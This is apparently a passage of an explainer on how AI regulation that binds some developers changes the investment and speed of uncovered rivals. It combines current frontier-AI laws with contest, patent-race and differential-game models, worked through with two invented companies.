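# How regulating some AI developers changes the investment and speed of those left unregulated

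## Who is covered by an AI rule, who is not, and what could change

Rules on AI development rarely bind every developer. A law applies only within its jurisdiction and may exempt companies below a certain size, and a voluntary pledge covers only the companies that sign it. Once a rule takes effect, the developers outside it may invest more, carry on as before or slow down. A rule that holds back one company while its closest rival speeds up could defeat its purpose.

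Alder and Birch are two invented companies that build general-purpose AI models, and Alder is in the lead. A new law limits the computing power Alder may use for training, but it doesn't apply to Birch, whose offices and customers are all abroad. Alder is the *covered developer* and Birch is the *uncovered developer*. A law that applied to both would be a *common rule*. The actual law's direct effect on Alder is fairly easy to predict, but its effect on Birch depends on Birch's own decisions about budgets, hiring and release dates, which can't be inferred from the text of the law.

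### Caps, standards and thresholds

The limit on Alder is a *capability cap*, an upper limit on how capable a developer's systems may be, or on the computing power or research effort behind them. Legislators may prefer to limit the inputs, since capability is hard to measure before a system exists. A *safety standard* requires a minimum of safety work or testing but sets no direct limit on capability, though meeting it may take money and months.

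A *computing-power threshold* is a set number of arithmetic operations for training a model, which lawmakers use to decide which developers have duties under a law. Developers may exceed the threshold, but doing so subjects them to reporting, testing and paperwork requirements.

The current laws on the most advanced models are safety standards in this sense. The California, New York and Illinois laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring evaluations, adversarial testing and cybersecurity for models in its top tier. None of the four laws limits how capable a model can be, so Alder's predicament is still hypothetical.

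### Too small for the rule

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, has two size tests, one for training compute and one for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, must publish a basic transparency report at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, mainly publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

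So a start-up with plenty of funding but little revenue could train a model above the threshold and still owe only the lighter duties. The legislature chose this knowingly. In its findings, it refers to sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but concedes that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment delayed enforcement until January 2027 and defined a large developer by revenue instead of computing power. Changing the definition in this way can move a company into or out of the upper tier even if the company itself hasn't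 changed. Illinois' SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a requirement that large frontier developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Under the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall in the EU's top tier but below California's threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can contest the classification by showing that the model poses no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*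 (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises the July 2026 amendments, which postponed a separate set of duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

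### Out of reach, or outside the pledge

Most regulation ends at the border. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the usual reasons in *AI regulation*: governments answer first to their own citizens, and detecting and punishing violations costs less at home than abroad. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It covers a foreign company that offers its model to New Yorkers, but not one that trains abroad and serves nobody in New York, however capable its model. The act also defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental body, which excludes a laboratory that a foreign state runs itself.

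An AI rule can thus cover foreign developers too. The European Commission asked companies, including Chinese firms, about their safety and security measures in late August 2026, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies that October.

Lancieri and colleagues describe two alternatives to compliance for a company covered by a rule. It can withdraw from the market, or it can evade the rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere while still serving the same customers. Their example of evasion is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and European readers could still use the service. Such moves are cheap for software companies compared with, say, relocating a car plant. Governments can respond by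 extending their laws to conduct abroad, as American and European competition authorities did with international cartels. Lancieri and colleagues think the prospect of this response helps keep evasion fairly rare.

Voluntary pledges are the easiest rules to avoid, since a developer can simply not sign. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, but a company that declines the code must still meet the act's requirements some other way. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was urging the industry to slow down voluntarily in September 2026. No law would require developers that declined to join such a slowdown to comply with it.

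All these boundaries can change. The European computing threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. More efficient training methods, however, can keep capable models below the threshold. An analysis by Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the observation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached frontier capability with less computing power than the threshold assumes. The Commission must update its numbers when the technology requires it, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Congress could also change which developers are covered in the United States. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 keeps the $500 million test but would bar states for three years from legislating on how developers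 build their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Four outcomes that come apart

People who ask whether a rule on Alder "speeds up" Birch may have any of four things in mind:

- Birch's investment, meaning what it spends on research and computing power;
- Birch's speed, meaning how fast its systems improve;
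- the gap in capability between Birch and Alder;
- the date at which anyone at all reaches some given level of capability.

In an example with invented numbers, Alder starts at 60 on a capability scale, Birch starts at 50, and the regulator is concerned about systems that reach 100. Each unit of yearly spending adds one point a year. With no rule, both companies spend 10 units a year, so Alder stays 10 points ahead and reaches 100 after four years. If a rule caps Alder's research effort at 4 units a year, Alder gains only 4 points a year.

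The last two rows of the table add a *spillover*, which is progress that one developer gains from another's research without paying for it. Birch gains 0.4 of a point for every point that Alder gains, by reading Alder's papers and studying its products. Birch therefore needs to spend only 6 units before the rule to improve by 10 points a year.

| Case | Birch's spending per year | Birch's points per year | Position after two years | First arrival at 100 |
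|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | Alder ahead by 10 | 4.0 years (Alder) |
| Rule, Birch spends more | 12 | 12 | Birch ahead by 6 | 4.2 years (Birch) |
| Rule, Birch spends much more | 14 | 14 | Birch ahead by 10 | 3.6 years (Birch) |
| Rule, Birch spends less | 7 | 7 | Alder ahead by 4 | 7.1 years (Birch) |
| Spillover, no rule | 6 | 10 | Alder ahead by 10 | 4.0 years (Alder) |
| Spillover and rule, Birch spends more | 7 | 8.6 | Alder ahead by 0.8 | 5.8 years (Birch) |

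When Birch raises its spending to 12, it improves a fifth faster than before, but the world reaches 100 slightly later because Alder, which would have got there first, is now under a cap. Birch has 50 points to cover, so it must improve by more than 12.5 points a year to beat Alder's old date, which it does if it spends 14. When Birch cuts its spending to 7, the gap between the two companies still shrinks because Alder has slowed down more. A shrinking gap is therefore poor evidence that a rival has accelerated.

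With the spillover, Birch's spending rises by a sixth while its speed falls by 14 percent. An observer who saw only Birch's accounts would correctly report that the rule had increased investment, but would miss the slowdown, which shows up in the timing of its models.

The example leaves out a lot. In practice, the cost of each point of progress varies, and if Birch is the less careful company, a regulator may care as much about which company gets there first as about when it happens.

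### Why a rival would do more, or less

The table takes Birch's spending as given. Economists explain such spending as Birch's *best response*, the choice that serves Birch best given what Alder does. That choice depends on the return on one more unit of effort, so a cap on Alder may leave Birch much better off without giving it any reason to spend more.

If the cap raises that return, Birch does more as Alder does less, and the two companies' efforts are *strategic substitutes*. If the cap lowers it, Birch also does less, and their efforts are *strategic complements*. These terms describe how the companies' efforts respond to each other, not whether their products are alike. Formally, which case applies depends on how steeply Birch's payoff rises with extra effort, and that can change with the distance between the two companies.

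Some of the payoff comes from *business stealing*, the profit that a developer gains at a rival's expense by being ahead. Suppose Alder's customers will switch to whichever model is better. With Alder under a cap, a modest improvement might be enough for Birch to win them, which gives it a reason to spend more. But Birch might win them without changing its plans, in which case extra spending would gain it little. Spillovers could also raise or lower Birch's spending. Once Alder's research slows, Birch may pay for work it used to get free, as in the last row of the table. But if Birch's own research builds on Alder's, each dollar it spends will achieve less, and it may cut back.

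This suggests two opposing intuitions. The first is that the rival tries harder because it now has a chance at a prize that seemed lost. Much political argument against AI regulation takes this form. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. The paper's examples include OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The second intuition is that the rival relaxes. It was spending heavily because Alder was close behind or pulling further ahead, and without that pressure it can save money, take longer over testing, or wait.

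Abiri rejects the Regulation Sacrifice, partly because leads do not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is a good reason to doubt that speed brings lasting dominance. It is much less informative about Birch's best response, since the gap did not shrink because of a cap on American developers. Fast diffusion also supports both intuitions. A follower that can close a gap in months has a real opening when the leader stops, but if it closed the gap largely by copying, it then has less to copy.

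### What evidence can show

Each intuition is coherent, so the dispute is about which assumptions fit actual developers. A mathematical model can show which assumptions make Birch speed up and which make it slow down, and we can use it to find arguments that rely on one of these assumptions without stating it. It cannot show whether the assumptions are true of any real company.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can handicap one player, keep everything else the same and watch how the opponent responds, so they can be confident about cause and effect. But the stakes are small, and the players have no investors, export markets or government backing.

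Earlier cases of partial regulation, in other industries and in arms control, have real stakes and long records. Environmental economists summarise such cases by *leakage*, which is the rise in activity that a rule causes among uncovered parties, as a share of the fall among covered parties. In the spillover example, Alder cuts its spending by 6 units and Birch adds 1, so leakage in spending is about 17 percent. Leakage in speed is about minus 23 percent, because Birch slows down too. Anyone reporting leakage therefore has to say what they are measuring. Leakage figures from other industries may not carry over well to AI, since a steel or cement maker gains little from its competitor's research.

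The evidence from AI developers themselves comes from the right companies, but it covers a short period, and several things usually change at once. Outsiders can also see budgets more easily than research speed, so there is more evidence about investment, although speed may matter more. The laws in force are safety standards that mostly require documents, tests and reports, so if a rival doesn't react to them, that is very little evidence of how it would react to a cap.

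## One-shot contest and patent-race models

The simplest models of a race have a single prize, and each competitor chooses its effort once, without seeing the others' progress. Economists developed such models to study lobbying, lawsuits and patents. Two of the best known differ on whether Birch would speed up or slow down if a rule held Alder back.

### The Tullock contest

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If Alder puts in effort x and Birch puts in effort y, Birch wins with probability y/(x + y). According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026), the model has become the usual starting point for work on research races, lobbying and elections.

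Suppose the prize is worth V and each unit of effort costs Birch c. Birch's expected profit is

Vy/(x + y) − cy.

One more unit of effort raises Birch's chance of winning by x/(x + y)². Birch therefore keeps adding effort until the extra gain, Vx/(x + y)², has fallen to c. Solving for y gives its best response:

y = √(Vx/c) − x.

This curve rises and then falls because Birch needs little effort to beat a rival that hardly tries, and an extra unit of effort barely changes its odds against a much stronger one. Birch tries hardest when x = V/(4c), where its own effort is also V/(4c) and the contest is even.

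Now suppose the prize is 100 and a unit of effort costs Alder 1 and Birch 2, perhaps because Birch pays more for chips. With no rule, Alder's effort settles at 22.2 and Birch's at 11.1, because each is the best response to the other. The table shows Birch's best response as a rule caps Alder's effort at lower and lower levels.

| Alder's effort | Birch's effort | Total effort | Birch's chance of winning | Birch's expected profit |
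|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.2 (no cap) | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33% | 11 |
| 18 | 12 | 30 | 40% | 16 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 8 | 12 | 20 | 60% | 36 |
| 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 67% | 44 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% | 64 |

Birch increases its effort only slightly under a mild cap. Its largest increase, at a cap of 12.5, is 1.4 units, while Alder cuts its effort by 9.7 units, so leakage in effort is about 14 percent. Leakage is highest for very slight caps, at about 25 percent in this example, and in a Tullock contest it stays below half however weak the laggard is. Total effort equals √(Vx/c), where x is Alder's effort, so any cap that lowers Alder's effort also lowers the total.

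If the cap is below about 5.6, Birch's effort falls below its starting level of 11.1, because Birch is already likely to win and more effort against such a weak opponent would gain it little. Its expected profit still rises as the cap tightens.

### When the rule binds the laggard

Suppose instead that the law caps Birch's effort at 4. Alder's best response is √(100 × 4) − 4 = 16, down from 22.2, because it now needs less effort to stay ahead of Birch. Any cap that binds Birch has this effect, since Alder's best response rises with Birch's effort until that effort reaches 25. Birch has cut its effort by 7.1 units and Alder by 6.2, so leakage is about minus 88 percent.

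Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, established the general result for two unequal players. The underdog reduces its effort when the favourite increases its own (strategic substitutes), whereas the favourite increases its effort when the underdog does (strategic complements). Dixit studied what a player would do if it could commit to a level of effort in advance, and found that the favourite would commit to more than its equilibrium effort and the underdog to less. Each gains because its rival then exerts less effort.

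The result describes small changes around the equilibrium, but a severe cap can turn the underdog into the favourite. This is why Birch's effort in the table starts to fall once its chance of winning passes one half. In the Tullock contest, a national rule would therefore make foreign developers try harder only if they are behind and the rule doesn't put them far in front.

The choice of the lottery formula also partly determines the result. Sorokin and Matros show that in every Tullock contest, more effort by the leader lowers the return on the laggard's effort, whatever the parameter values. They call this suppression and offer an alternative formula that also allows the reverse, which they call empowerment. In their formula, the effect of one player's effort on the other's return equals the gap between their efforts multiplied by a constant, whose sign determines which case applies.

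Sorokin and Matros's example of empowerment is a research race with weak patents, where spillovers from the leader make the laggard's own research more productive. In such a race, even a mild cap on the leader could lead the laggard to cut back. They conclude that several familiar results of contest theory depend on assuming suppression and don't hold for contests in general.

### Patent races and the timing of costs

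A patent race, unlike a Tullock contest, includes timing. The prize goes to whoever makes a discovery first, so a rule can change the date of the discovery as well as the winner. Let h be Birch's *discovery rate*, the chance per year that it makes the discovery if nobody has made it yet, and let a be Alder's. Birch's spending y raises h, with diminishing returns. Birch wins with probability h/(a + h), and the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(a + h) years. Birch's chance at the prize is worth Vh/(a + h + r) today, where r is the interest rate at which it discounts later income.

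In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each company pays for all its research at the start. Birch's expected profit is Vh/(a + h + r) − y, and its best choice satisfies

Vh′ × (a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1,

where h′ is the rise in the discovery rate from one more unit of spending. A rule that holds Alder back lowers a. If h is smaller than a + r, the fraction then gets larger, another unit of spending earns more, and Birch speeds up. If h is larger than a + r, the fraction gets smaller once a falls, and Birch slows down. So Birch responds to a slight slowing of Alder by speeding up, unless its discovery rate already exceeds Alder's by more than the interest rate.

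This is close to the Tullock result because Loury's profit formula turns into Tullock's when r is zero and the discovery rate is proportional to spending. Baye and Hoppe (2003) analyze the link between the two families of models in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

Lee and Wilde (1980) reworked Loury's model, under the same main title, with a different assumption about costs. Birch may still owe a fixed sum at the start, but it now pays y every year until somebody makes the discovery. Leaving out the fixed sum, which doesn't affect the choice of y, its expected profit is

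W = (Vh − y)/(a + h + r),

and its best choice satisfies h′(V − W) = 1. W is the value to Birch of still being in the race. Birch gives up W when it wins, so its net gain from winning is V − W. A slower Alder makes W larger, because Birch is less likely to lose the prize in any given year. That shrinks the net gain from winning, and Birch slows down. In this model it does so whether it is ahead or behind.

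A numerical example shows both responses. The prize is 100, the interest rate is 5 percent, and a rule cuts Alder's discovery rate from 20 percent a year to 10 percent. In each model, doubling the discovery rate quadruples the research cost, and costs are set so that Birch's discovery rate is 10 percent a year before the rule.

| When Birch pays | Birch's spending | Birch's discovery rate | Expected wait for the first discovery |
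|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (Loury) | 10.2, then 12.2 | 10%, then 10.9% | 3.3 years, then 4.8 |
| Every year (Lee and Wilde) | 4.2 a year, then 3.5 | 10%, then 9.2% | 3.3 years, then 5.2 |

In both models, before Birch adjusts its spending, the rule raises the expected winnings from one more unit of that spending by about 18 percent, because Birch has longer to finish first. In Loury's model the extra unit is spent only once, so its cost doesn't change and Birch spends more. In Lee and Wilde's model the extra unit is spent every year, and Birch can expect to spend it for more years because Alder is slower. This raises the expected cost by about 31 percent, more than the expected winnings rise, so Birch spends less.

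Birch's response changes the expected date of the first discovery only modestly. If Birch had stayed at 10 percent, the expected wait would have been 5 years. Speeding up shortens the wait to 4.8 years, and slowing down lengthens it to 5.2. Both are well above the 3.3 years expected with no rule.

Spending and speed can move in different directions here, as they did in the earlier spillover example. In Lee and Wilde's model, Birch's yearly budget falls by 16 percent, but the race lasts longer, so its expected total spending rises from about 14 to about 18.

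### Second prizes and other rivals

In both models, the loser gets nothing. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, kept running costs like Lee and Wilde's but added a payoff for the company that comes second and imitates the winner. If this payoff is smaller than the value of still being in the race, a faster rival is a threat and the two companies' efforts are strategic complements, as before. If it is larger, each company benefits when the other finishes first, and their efforts become strategic substitutes, which Doraszelski calls a waiting game. In his numerical example, each company's effort drops from 0.167 to 0.073 when second place pays as much as first.

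In a waiting game, a rule that holds Alder back makes Birch work harder, because Birch can no longer count on Alder to do the work. With the yearly costs in the example above, the race becomes a waiting game once second place is worth more than about 41, compared with 100 for first place. Birch could expect to earn the same 41 if it had no rival. Second place would have to be worth a lot to reverse Lee and Wilde's result, though it might be for a developer that can copy a leader's methods within months.

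The two original models disagree in the same way about a rule that drives a developer out altogether. Loury found that identical companies each invest less as the number of competitors grows, so the remaining companies would each invest more after a ban. Lee and Wilde found the opposite, so in their model the remaining companies would each invest less. In Loury's model the first discovery still comes later when there are fewer companies, because the extra investment by those that remain doesn't make up for the loss of the one that left.

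AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre, or a chip contract that Birch can't cancel, resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model. Salaries and computing power rented by the month are closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs. The division isn't clean, since Birch could sell spare chips or use them to serve customers. In Loury's model, Birch speeds up only if it hasn't yet invested when the rule arrives. If the money is already committed, Birch may not be able to respond until it plans its next data centre.

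### A cap on everyone

In a Tullock contest, the company that tries harder may still lose. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) instead studies an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder always wins and the losers also pay their bids. The bidders are two lobbyists who want the same political favour, but the paper notes that the auction also suits research contests. It would suit AI if nearly all customers moved to whichever AI model was slightly better.

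Say the prize is worth 100 to Alder and 50 to Birch. (This matches the earlier example, since doubling Birch's costs affects its choices in the same way as halving its prize.) Each company has to bid unpredictably, because a rival that foresaw its bid could bid slightly more. With no cap, Alder's bids average 25 and Birch's average 12.5. Birch bids nothing half the time, because Alder can always afford to go higher.

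Now suppose a common rule caps both companies' bids at 24. Birch can match Alder's highest allowed bid, and an even chance at a prize of 50 is worth 25 to Birch, so both companies bid 24. Total spending rises from 37.5 to 48, mostly because Birch's spending almost doubles while Alder's hardly changes. In this example, any common cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending, and a lower cap reduces it. Common caps between 25 and 50 change how the companies spread their bids but not their average spending.

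The outcome is very different if the cap binds only Alder, a case Che and Gale did not analyse. Birch can then be certain of winning the prize by bidding just above the cap. The table gives the averages when each company responds to the other as well as it can.

| Rule | Alder's average spending | Birch's average spending | Total | Birch's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
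| Cap of 24 on both | 24 | 24 | 48 | 50% |
| Cap of 24 on Alder only | 5.8 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 94% |
| Cap of 40 on both | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25% |
| Cap of 40 on Alder only | 16 | 32 | 48 | 84% |

A cap of 40 is well above the 25 that Alder bid on average without it. Applied to both developers, the cap changes nothing on average, but applied to Alder alone, it leads Birch to spend more than twice as much as before, and leakage is over 200 percent. Leakage stays below 50 percent in the Tullock contest because a small lead is worth less there. When the better model takes the whole market, a mild cap on the leader lets the laggard guarantee a win, and it will spend a lot to do so.

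In the Tullock contest, neither a common cap nor a cap on one company raises total effort. A common cap of 8 holds Alder and Birch to 8 each, for a total of 16. If the cap applies only to Alder, Birch's effort is 12 and the total is 20.

Che and Gale suggest that limiting each company's research spending could raise total spending and bring forward the expected date of an innovation. They also show that a common cap can draw in competitors who would otherwise stay out. For example, if four developers value the prize at 100, 50, 45 and 40, only the top two compete without a cap. A cap of 14 each brings in the third, and total spending rises from 37.5 to 42.

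Later work narrowed these findings. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein objected that a cap has no effect if bidders can exceed it at a cost that rises smoothly from zero, according to Che and Gale's (2006) reply. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine let the politician who awards the prize favour one side. Once a cap binds in their model, tightening it always reduces expected total spending. The equivalent for AI might be customers who prefer one developer's products for reasons other than capability, which would make a small lead in capability worth less.

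### What one-shot models leave out

All these models fix the value of the prize, but a rule could change it. If the law keeps Alder's best system off the market, first place may be worth more to Birch. If investors expect similar rules to reach Birch soon, it may be worth less. In the Tullock example, with Alder capped at 12.5, a 20 percent rise in the prize adds 2.4 units to Birch's effort. The cap itself added only 1.4, so an error about the prize could easily have a larger effect on the result than the cap does.

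The two patent-race models also assume that the companies' discovery rates add up. *Returns to Scale and Strategic Regimes in Innovation Races* (Müller and Upmann, 2026) lets the combined rate of two companies be higher or lower than the sum. If their research largely overlaps, the second company gains little by joining, and each tries to enter first. If each company's research makes the other's sufficiently more productive, they invest at the same time, and a rule that delayed one might also delay the other.

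A more basic limitation is that the companies choose once and nothing builds up. Doraszelski (2003) points out that in Loury's and Lee and Wilde's models, what a company learned from past research doesn't affect its current choices. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects more bluntly that such a game isn't a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. Alder's "lead" in the examples was only a lower cost or a higher discovery rate. A real leader under a cap would keep the models, staff and know-how it already had, and Birch's response might depend on how far behind it still was. Differential games can represent this because capability accumulates in them and each company can react to the other's progress. One-shot models also assume that the loser loses only money, which rules out any catastrophe that would harm both companies.

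## Differential games of capability investment

In a *differential game*, players act in continuous time, and their choices change a state, such as capability, that affects their later payoffs. Unlike in the one-shot models, Alder can therefore build up a lead, and it keeps that lead when a rule stops it from going further.

### Where a cap enters the game

In this game, the *state* is the capability of each company's systems at a given moment, and the *control* is the yearly investment each company chooses at every moment. The *law of motion* is the rule for how fast the state changes under any given controls. The *payoff* is the sum of a company's profits over time, with later profits counting for less. In an *equilibrium*, neither company could raise its payoff by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

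The plans a company can make depend on what it can observe. In an *open-loop equilibrium*, each company fixes its whole path of investment at the start, knowing only the initial state. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each company's investment depends on the current state, so the rivals react to each other's progress. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026) defines the same two kinds of strategy and calls the second "feedback". In the linear games that engineers often study, a feedback strategy is a fixed plan plus a correction proportional to how far the state has drifted from the planned path, as *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* (2023) shows. Open-loop plans are usually easier to find. Solutions of classical differential games are typically open-loop, according to *From open-loop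 representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (Braun, Molloy and colleagues, 2026).

A rule can limit Alder's control or its state. A cap on yearly training spending limits the control, so Alder can still improve, but more slowly. A ban on systems above a certain capability limits the state, so Alder has to stop once it reaches that capability. Limits on controls are routine in differential games. For example, the pursuit game that Braun and colleagues study limits how sharply the fleeing vehicle can turn. Both kinds of limit make equilibria harder to calculate. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* gives a method that handles both, but its proven error bound covers only games without limits.

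No published differential game appears to cap one AI developer and leave its rivals free. The closest is a calculation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which each laboratory divides its resources between customers, capability research and safety research. When the laboratories race and each puts 5 percent into safety, each puts 50 percent into capability research, and the probability of a catastrophe is 75 percent. The paper then holds one laboratory's capability research to 0.06 percent, the share the laboratories would choose if they coordinated. In the new equilibrium among the rivals, each cuts its capability research from 50 to 35 percent, so leakage is negative, at about minus 30 percent for each rival.

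The probability of a catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as a common rule at the same level would achieve. The rivals may slow down because they have one fewer competitor to beat. In the paper's calculations, removing the contest between the laboratories closes about nine-tenths of the gap in risk between racing and coordination. But the laboratories also share the danger, so the result doesn't show what unregulated rivals would do if they cared only about profits.

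Other models have one of the two features. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) lets a regulator set different safety floors for two companies, but its game has a few sequential moves. In 2024, Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed rules for several AI firms, but *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that their model has no competition between the firms. A very simple differential game can show what a one-sided cap does when profit is the only concern.

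### An open-loop game with no spillover

Write kᵢ for Alder's capability, kⱼ for Birch's and uⱼ for Birch's investment. Each year Birch earns

pkⱼ − bkᵢkⱼ − cuⱼ²/2,

and its capability changes at the rate

dkⱼ/dt = uⱼ − d·kⱼ.

Here p is what a unit of capability would earn Birch if Alder had none, and b is how much each unit of Alder's capability reduces those earnings. The cost of investment rises with its square, so building capability quickly is expensive. Capability in this game means something like the commercial value of a company's systems. The d on the right-hand side is the share of capability that goes out of date each year, so a company's capability falls unless it keeps investing.

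Suppose Birch adds one more unit of capability today. The unit earns p − bkᵢ a year, but it fades at the rate d and Birch discounts later income at the rate r, so if Alder's capability stays the same, the unit is worth (p − bkᵢ)/(r + d) in total. The last unit of investment costs cuⱼ. Birch invests until the cost equals the worth:

uⱼ = (p − bkᵢ)/(c(r + d)).

In the long run, investment replaces only what goes out of date, so Birch's capability settles at uⱼ/d. If Alder's capability is changing, the value q of a unit of Birch's capability follows dq/dt = (r + d)q − (p − bkᵢ), and Birch sets cuⱼ equal to q at every moment.

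In one example, p = 10, b = 0.5, c = 10, r = 0.1 and d = 0.4, and Alder's capability is 10. Alder would choose that level if a unit of capability earned it 21.25 instead of 10, perhaps because it has more customers. An extra unit of capability earns Birch 10 − 5 = 5 a year, so Birch invests 5/5 = 1.0 a year and its capability is 2.5. If a rule caps Alder's capability at 8, an extra unit earns Birch 6 a year instead. Birch then invests 1.2 a year, and its capability eventually reaches 3.0.

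Alder has lost 2 units of capability and Birch has gained 0.5, so leakage is 25 percent. In general, leakage in this game equals b/(cd(r + d)). It is higher when Alder takes more of Birch's business and lower when investment is expensive or capability goes out of date quickly.

Birch's investment stays 20 percent higher for as long as the cap lasts, but its extra speed fades within a few years. Its capability grows by 0.2 units a year right after the cap takes effect, then more and more slowly until it levels off at 3.0. A regulator that tracked only Birch's spending would not see this slowdown.

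A limit on Alder's investment has the same end result as a capability cap, but takes longer. Alder needs to invest 4 a year to keep its capability at 10, and a ceiling of 3.2 a year brings it down to 8 as its older systems go out of date. The table compares this limit with a cap that makes Alder withdraw its best systems on the first day.

| | Alder's investment limited to 3.2 | Alder's capability limited to 8 |
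|---|---|---|
| Birch's investment on the first day | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Alder's capability after two years | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Birch's investment after two years | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Birch's capability after two years | 2.68 | 2.78 |
| Birch's capability in the long run | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Birch's investment jumps on the first day in both cases because Birch looks ahead. If the government announced the capability cap two years in advance and Alder stayed at 10 until the cap began, Birch would raise its investment to 1.07 on the day of the announcement. A study that compared Birch's budget just before and just after the cap took effect would miss that increase.

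### If a stronger rival makes progress pay more

The result depends on the sign of b. The table repeats the calculation with three values and leaves everything else unchanged.

| b | Birch's investment, before and after the cap | Birch's capability, before and after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0, then 1.2 | 2.5, then 3.0 |
| 0 | 2.0, then 2.0 | 5.0, then 5.0 |
| −0.5 | 3.0, then 2.8 | 7.5, then 7.0 |

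A positive b suits two companies that sell similar products to the same customers. When Alder is strong, a modest improvement wins Birch little extra business. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar assumption about two AI companies in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where one company's progress lowers the return on the other's.

When b is zero, the cap doesn't change Birch's investment, even if Alder's progress greatly harms Birch. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race with a payoff of this kind, in which a country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses loses relative security if its opponent continues, and the paper concludes that both will cut safety work to the minimum. But the two capabilities enter the payoff separately, so capping one country makes the other safer without changing the return on its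 next unit of capability, and the other races just as hard as it would without the cap.

A negative b means that a stronger Alder makes Birch's progress more valuable. This might happen if Alder's systems created a market that Birch could also sell to. A business that has reorganised its work around Alder's AI agents may want a second supplier, so a better product from Birch would earn more than it would have before. Security could be another case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race in which defenders' detection tools have to keep up with attackers' capability. If Birch's main customer is a government that fears Alder's systems, it might spend less on Birch if Alder were weaker. Each gain by Alder would also leave the government worse off, but as in the case where b is zero, that loss doesn't affect the investment decision.

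Both effects could be present at once, with ordinary business customers raising b and a worried government lowering it. Birch might also learn from Alder's research. This spillover belongs in the law of motion, where it changes how much a unit of Birch's investment achieves.

A cap might also change c, the cost of investment. In *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft about two AI laboratories, training models and serving customers draw on the same fixed stock of computing power. Customers spend a fixed amount, and the rental price is that amount divided by the computing power left to serve them. Suppose there are 100 units of computing power, of which Alder uses 40 for training and Birch uses 10. If a rule cuts Alder's use to 30, the computing power left for customers rises from 50 units to 60, and the price falls by a sixth. Birch's investment is inversely proportional to c, so if computing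 power were its only expense, it would invest a fifth more, whatever the sign of b. Its extra purchases would then push the price partway back up. This effect is as large as the whole response in the first example, but it disappears if chip makers cut production when Alder buys less.

### When the companies watch each other

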